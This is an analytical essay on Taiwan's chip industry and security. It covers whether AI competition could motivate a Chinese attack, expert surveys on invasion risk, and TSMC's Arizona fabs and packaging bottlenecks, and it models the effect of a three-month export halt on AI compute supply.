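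*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) examines that second motive. It argues that American export controls have cut China off from many of the best chips made in Taiwan, so China has less to lose if production stops, while American AI companies still depend on it. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States was close to a decisive lead in AI, they could cut off the chips to slow it down.

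McCallion's points about captured fabs do not rebut this argument, because China would not need to run the fabs or even keep them intact. Once American fabs and packaging plants can meet most of the demand from American companies, China gains less by cutting off Taiwan. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick do not expect the United States to reach meaningful independence before 2030. They warn that until then, Beijing might see a shrinking window in which an attack would do the most damage. The Arizona expansion could therefore make Taiwan safer in the long run but less safe in the next few years.

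This could lead to war only if Chinese leaders thought advanced AI was both near and decisive, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick say it is debatable whether they do. They note that China seems more interested in applying AI in areas such as robotics, that its economy is fragile and that its army has little combat experience. They expect politics to remain the main consideration in any decision about Taiwan. They also put Chinese AI models only a few months behind American ones, a gap too small to justify a war, although a shortage of chips could widen it.

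China also has less dangerous ways to pressure the United States. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earth metals and magnets, which many American manufacturers need. China's dominance in rare earths was one subject of Nystedt's insideHPC podcast interview that November. Beijing can tighten such controls or lift them as part of a deal, but it cannot undo an attack on Taiwan. The AI motive is best understood as an additional reason for China to act if it is already close to doing so for other reasons. *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026), a book chapter on Taiwan's chip industry, takes a similar view of the shield in general, treating dependence on Taiwan both as a reason for other countries to prevent a disruption and as an invitation to coerce the island or secure control of its fabs.

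### What experts expect China to do

In September 2022 Nystedt posted about a survey by the ChinaPower project at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, which had asked 64 experts, most of them former US officials or government analysts, how likely China was to launch an amphibious invasion of Taiwan within ten years. Nystedt used the words "will invade", but 63 percent of the experts had chosen "possible", 27 percent "unlikely" and only 8 percent "likely". Someone who thinks the chance is one in ten could reasonably answer "possible".

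The experts were more worried about force short of invasion, such as a blockade. Thirty percent thought it likely within ten years, and another 22 percent very likely. About 83 percent believed that China did not plan to use significant military force by 2027, and 84 percent believed that it was willing to wait for unification but would not accept the present situation forever. But more than three-quarters said that China would invade within six months if Taiwan declared independence. These answers suggest that the experts thought political events were more likely than a fixed timetable to trigger a war.

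Other surveys produced very different headlines, partly because their questions differed. International Business Times reported an Atlantic Council survey in which 70 percent of respondents agreed that China would try to retake Taiwan by force within ten years. The respondents were strategists and forecasters from around the world rather than China specialists, and they agreed or disagreed with a statement instead of rating its likelihood on a scale.

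In another CSIS survey, conducted in late 2023, Lin, Hart and colleagues questioned 52 American experts and 35 from Taiwan. Loh (2024) reports in *China doesn't have the military power to successfully invade Taiwan* that only 27 percent of the Americans thought China could carry out a successful amphibious invasion. Their answers concern China's ability to succeed, so they don't rule out a failed attempt.

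None of these results measures how much chips affect Beijing's thinking, but the 2022 survey is relevant to the silicon shield argument's other claim, about Washington. All 64 experts thought China already expected the United States to send forces in response to an unprovoked attack on Taiwan, and two-thirds thought China expected the United States to accept substantial costs. That expectation could deter China even if the United States would stay out.

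### Whether chips commit Washington

McCallion objects that losing Taiwan's chips would be very damaging, but a war with China would be far worse, so it makes little sense to fight one to protect the supply. Kavanagh, who also works at Defense Priorities, reaches the same conclusion with newer figures. She cites an industry estimate that the United States will be able to make about 30 percent of the most advanced chips by 2032. She thinks losing Taiwan would then be a serious but survivable blow.

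McCallion and Kavanagh are both arguing about what the United States should do, but the shield depends on whether it would fight. A president could decide to fight for reasons they think are bad. Kavanagh sees a reasonable chance that the United States would intervene under its present policy, perhaps because China strikes US forces nearby or because political pressure builds, and she wants the policy changed for that reason.

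A Taipei Times (2025) opinion piece calls the silicon shield a myth and argues that Taiwan would matter to the United States even with an economy the size of Guam's. It points out that Washington supported Taiwan when the island was a dictatorship. Congress also passed the Taiwan Relations Act eight years before TSMC existed, which supports the argument. The article adds that the idea harms Taiwan's reputation, because it makes the Taiwanese look as if they are holding the world hostage and their partners look as if they care only about chips.

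Su also mentioned the shipping lanes near Taiwan in the Taipei Times explainer. The 2025 US National Security Strategy, which Kavanagh quotes, cites chips as one reason Taiwan matters but puts more weight on its position in the western Pacific. Kavanagh replies that American ships could reach most Asian markets by other routes. Even so, the Strategy is better evidence of official thinking than any theory about chips, and it suggests that a new fab in Arizona removes only part of Washington's interest in Taiwan.

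The fabs will also reduce American dependence slowly. The 2026 pledge could raise Arizona's eventual share of TSMC's newest capacity above the about 30 percent planned in 2025, but TSMC is also expanding in Taiwan. Switching to another foundry is expensive too. Nystedt told UncoverAlpha that adapting a 2nm design to another company's fab costs about $800 million.

Ko is therefore right that TSMC's Arizona expansion weakens one American reason to defend Taiwan, though probably not by much this decade. Su's hope that the investment will earn goodwill is harder to assess, because the pledge does not oblige the United States to do anything in return. Sung Wen-Ti of the Atlantic Council told the Taipei Times that the pledge's effect would depend on Trump's mood and on whether Beijing made him a better offer.

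## AI chips made in Arizona but packaged in Taiwan

On 16 June 2025 Nystedt relayed a report that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, made at TSMC's first Arizona fab, were going back to Taiwan for advanced packaging. Later that month TrendForce (2025) summarised a similar story from Taiwan's Commercial Times, which said the fab had delivered its first chips for Apple, Nvidia and AMD. According to TweakTown's *TSMC Arizona chips being flown back to TSMC in Taiwan*, Nystedt also relayed a comment from the president of EVA Airways, who saw the flights as new cargo business. Air freight is a small expense for goods this light and valuable; the bigger problem is that the chips can't be used until they have been packaged in Taiwan.

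### The route of a Blackwell processor

Nvidia designs its Blackwell AI processors, launched in 2024, mainly in the United States. TSMC's fab in Phoenix then takes roughly three months to build the circuits on each wafer. A wafer holds several dozen dies, the rectangles of silicon that carry the circuits, and these go to Taiwan.

Each of Nvidia's top Blackwell products contains two large compute dies and eight stacks of HBM, according to I-Connect007. Most HBM comes from South Korea. In Taiwan, TSMC sets the dies and the memory side by side on a thin layer of fine wiring, then mounts the assembly on a larger base that connects it to a circuit board. TSMC calls this process chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, or CoWoS.

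After testing, the processor goes to a server factory in Taiwan, Mexico or the United States. The finished server then goes to a data centre, so a chip made in Phoenix may cross the Pacific twice before it is used in Arizona. Nystedt reported that Taiwan's six AI server makers had record revenue in September 2025, a sign of strong demand.

An American fab therefore replaces only one stage of production. If Taiwan's ports and airports closed, the fab could run at full speed and still add almost nothing to the supply of top AI processors. Some Nvidia products, such as the RTX Pro 6000, do not need CoWoS, but the largest AI systems do. Arizona is also a generation behind, because Nvidia designed Rubin, Blackwell's successor, for a 3nm process that Arizona will not run in volume until 2027.

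### Packaging plants in the United States

The American packaging company Amkor is building a $7 billion campus in Peoria, near Phoenix. Manufacturing Dive reports that construction should finish in mid-2027 and production should start in early 2028. In June 2026 TSMC agreed to buy advanced packaging and testing from Amkor (Evertiq, *TSMC partners with Amkor to accelerate advanced packaging in US*, 2026). The agreement runs for ten years (Chen, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*, 2026).

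TSMC is also building its own packaging plant in Phoenix. *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* quotes Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president, as saying the company aimed to have CoWoS there "before 2029". Work was still at an early stage in December 2026, and TSMC had not said which chips the plant would handle, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). If all these dates hold, Arizona will be making 3nm wafers for several months before either plant can package them.

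Intel may offer another way to package AI chips outside Taiwan. Its EMIB-T technology connects dies through small silicon bridges set into the base, and it already has a packaging plant in New Mexico. Asked about EMIB-T on TSMC's earnings call in July 2026, C.C. Wei told analysts that TSMC's packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed the competition because TSMC earns most of its money from wafers and can sell more of them if other companies do some of the packaging. But customers have to design a processor for Intel's method, so Intel could not package a finished Blackwell design in an emergency.

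Taiwan's packaging industry is growing as well. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) reports that TSMC is building one of the world's largest advanced packaging bases on sugarcane fields in Chiayi county. TSMC is also making larger packages. 张 reports that its current ones are five times the area that a lithography machine can expose at once, and that it is developing versions nine and fourteen times that area. The American plants will have to make these larger packages too, or the newest processors will still go to Taiwan for packaging.

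### What Arizona produces

Manufacturing in Arizona has gone well. The first fab has made 4nm chips in volume since late 2024, with yields (the share of chips on a wafer that work) comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix. Doubts about American yields had been a common argument against the project. TrendForce reports that TSMC's Arizona business made a profit of NT$16.1 billion (about $500 million) in 2025, after a loss of NT$14.3 billion the year before. The plant has supply risks of its own, and a shortage of industrial gas briefly disrupted it in 2025.

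Arizona's output is still small by TSMC's standards. Wccftech's *TSMC's Arizona Plant Finally Turns a Profit After Four Years of Struggle* cites reports of 10,000 to 30,000 wafers a month. TSMC's Nanjing plant makes about 60,000 a month, which TrendForce estimates is roughly 3 percent of the company's capacity. By that measure, Arizona would account for at most 1.5 percent, although its wafers are worth far more than the older types made in Nanjing.

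Apple uses a good part of this output. GeekRadar reports that the company expects more than 100 million chips from Arizona in 2026. If a wafer yields 500 chips, Apple needs about 17,000 wafers a month, which would leave little for AI processors unless the fab's output is near the top of the reported range. The number of chips per wafer could be quite different, because Apple's order covers several products.

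AMD has tested its fifth-generation EPYC server processors in Phoenix, according to GeekRadar. It also plans to make the sixth generation there, which is already on sale and uses a 2nm process, but has given no date. TSMC expects 2nm production in Arizona by the end of the decade. It broke ground on a fifth fab on 4 December 2026, also without giving a production date. The U.S. Department of Commerce counts 12 fabs and packaging plants in the full plan in *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). So far, one of the 12 is producing chips.

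### How slowly capacity moves

In June 2024 Nystedt relayed Wei's statement that 80 to 90 percent of TSMC's capacity was in Taiwan. In March 2025 he quoted Wei as saying that customers had booked the American fabs through 2027 and that TSMC was adding 11 production lines in Taiwan. Both posts relay a chief executive's account of his own company, but later events fit it. TSMC now plans 13 new plants in Taiwan, and TrendForce cites a report that customers have also reserved capacity at a fourth Arizona fab. With its fabs fully booked, Arizona would have no idle machines to take over work from Taiwan in an emergency.

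Nystedt's November 2025 thread on Elon Musk dealt with the five years that a new fab takes. Musk had asked chipmakers how long they would need, and Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying "they said five years to get to production", which he thought was too slow for Tesla. In March 2026 Musk announced Terafab, a joint Tesla and SpaceX chip project in Austin (Fortune, 2026). By October TSMC was discussing a role in it, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). Wei insisted that TSMC would have to operate any shared fab, so Musk's attempt to get around the chipmakers' timetable may end with another TSMC plant.

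Five years is about how long TSMC takes to get an Arizona fab from announcement to production. It announced its first fab there in May 2020 and reached volume production in late 2024. It announced plans for 3nm production at the second in December 2022 and expects to start in the third quarter of 2027. According to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026), machines were due to start arriving at the second fab in the last quarter of 2026 and at the third in September 2027.

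TSMC can build fabs faster in Taiwan. In October 2026 it announced another 3nm fab in Tainan, with production due in the first half of 2028, less than two years later. Wei said in July that a completely new process takes five to seven years from development to high-volume production.

None of this has caught up with demand. In June 2026, Wei said customers wanted more than TSMC could supply (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In October, he said the gap was still large and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). Customers may be overstating their needs to secure a bigger share. Wei joked that each of them tells him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth". Even if they are overstating their needs, TSMC has hardly any spare capacity to make up for lost production.

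### Three months without Taiwan's exports

Suppose that nothing can leave Taiwan for three months, but the island still has power and its fabs keep running. From the first day, finished AI processors would be stuck in Taiwan, and Arizona would have nowhere to send its wafers for packaging. If Arizona made 5,000 Blackwell wafers a month, with 40 good dies per wafer and two dies per processor, it would make enough dies for 100,000 processors a month. After three months, dies for 300,000 processors would be in storage.

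Server factories in Mexico and Texas would run short next, probably within weeks, because they depend on Taiwan for processors and for many circuit boards, connectors and cooling parts. Wei said in July that TSMC checks the progress of its customers' data centres to make sure chips do not end up in inventory. This is sensible when chips are scarce, but it leaves customers with few chips in reserve. TSMC had 82 days of inventory at the end of September 2026, according to 张. That figure includes unfinished wafers, and most of the stock is presumably in Taiwan, so it would be of little use abroad.

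Data centres under construction would then open late or partly empty. Existing ones would keep running, and their main worry would be spare parts. High-performance computing, which includes AI processors, brought TSMC about $32 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The halt would delay sales worth roughly that much at TSMC's prices, and considerably more at Nvidia's.

Samsung and Intel could replace very little of this in three months. Both have leading-edge fabs, but they can't make a chip designed for TSMC's process unless it is redesigned. Wei says changing foundries takes about five years, including making test chips and preparing capacity. He has a strong incentive to make switching sound hard, but even a much faster change would come too late. Samsung and Intel could make more of the chips that customers have already designed for them. Cloud companies could also keep old servers longer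 and reserve their newest ones for the most valuable work.

Once exports resumed, the stored processors could ship, and much of the missing supply would arrive late. Limited packaging capacity would still delay the wafers that had piled up in Arizona.

### Blockade, invasion and cost

A partial interruption, such as inspections that delay ships or a temporary closure of some air routes, would be milder than this example. Airlines could reroute some cargo, and the most valuable chips take up little room.

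A full blockade would be worse because it would also stop imports. Taiwan generates a large part of its electricity from imported natural gas and in recent years has stored only about 11 days' supply. The government could save power for the fabs by cutting off other users, but not indefinitely. A power failure can ruin many of the wafers inside a fab. After a three-month blockade, TSMC might need a month to restart its machines, three months to make new wafers, and another month for packaging and testing. Customers would then have waited eight months, including the blockade.

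An American cloud company with 100 units of computing power might plan to add another 100 over the year, all on processors that pass through Taiwan. With an eight-month gap in supply, it would add only about 33 and end the year with about 133 units, a third less than the planned 200. This assumes that every unfinished wafer is lost and that the company has no spare processors. The company would still have more computing power than at the start of the year, because a blockade would cut off new chips without affecting those already in use.

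An invasion could destroy Taiwan's fabs, put them under Chinese control or scatter their engineers. Recovery would then depend on building new plants elsewhere, which takes years even when TSMC's staff and suppliers in Taiwan can help. Arizona would be the best remaining site, but it would lack large-scale CoWoS packaging until 2028, and TSMC would have lost its main base.

Published cost estimates depend heavily on which of these events they assume. In 2022 Rhodium Group estimated that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk. It assumed that Taiwan's trade with the world stopped, and left out sanctions and any military response. The largest part was $1.6 trillion a year in revenue that companies could lose without Taiwanese chips. The estimate predates the AI boom, so it probably understates what AI companies would lose now.

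Bloomberg's 2024 estimate of $10 trillion for a war assumes that the United States joins the fighting. It includes lost chips, disrupted shipping, sanctions and a financial shock. Bloomberg's estimate for a blockade is about half as high, or 5 percent of world output. The blockade estimate is higher than Rhodium's mainly because it includes wider effects. The two also measure different things, since Bloomberg estimates lost output and Rhodium adds up activity that a blockade could disrupt. Neither figure is specific to AI compute.

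### Who would lose AI compute

American companies would lose the most new computing power, because they buy most of the best AI processors. Nvidia, AMD and Google all rely on TSMC, so customers could not avoid the shortage by switching between them. The largest cloud companies would probably get the first deliveries after a disruption, since they have the biggest contracts and the most cash. Start-ups and universities that rent computing power would face higher prices much sooner, even while all existing data centres kept running.

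China's position is harder to judge because its own AI chips once depended on Taiwan too. On 17 April 2025 Nystedt relayed a finding by the research firm SemiAnalysis that TSMC had made most of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips, China's main alternative to Nvidia's. American export controls barred TSMC from supplying Huawei, but the orders appear to have come through another Chinese company, Sophgo, which denied any business with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo in 2024, so a blockade today would not cut off a regular supply to Huawei.

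Huawei has since relied more on SMIC, which makes Ascend dies in China without the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026. But the research firm TechInsights took apart samples of the 910C that autumn and found TSMC dies and South Korean memory, evidently from old stocks. Huawei has announced its own HBM to replace imports.

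If a blockade left China's other trade open, SMIC could keep producing while American companies waited for TSMC, so China would close some of the gap in computing power. A three-month halt would not be long enough for China to overcome the large American lead in installed processors, but a halt of several years might be. An invasion would probably bring sanctions on the foreign machines, parts and materials that SMIC still needs, and China's output of AI chips could then fall as well.
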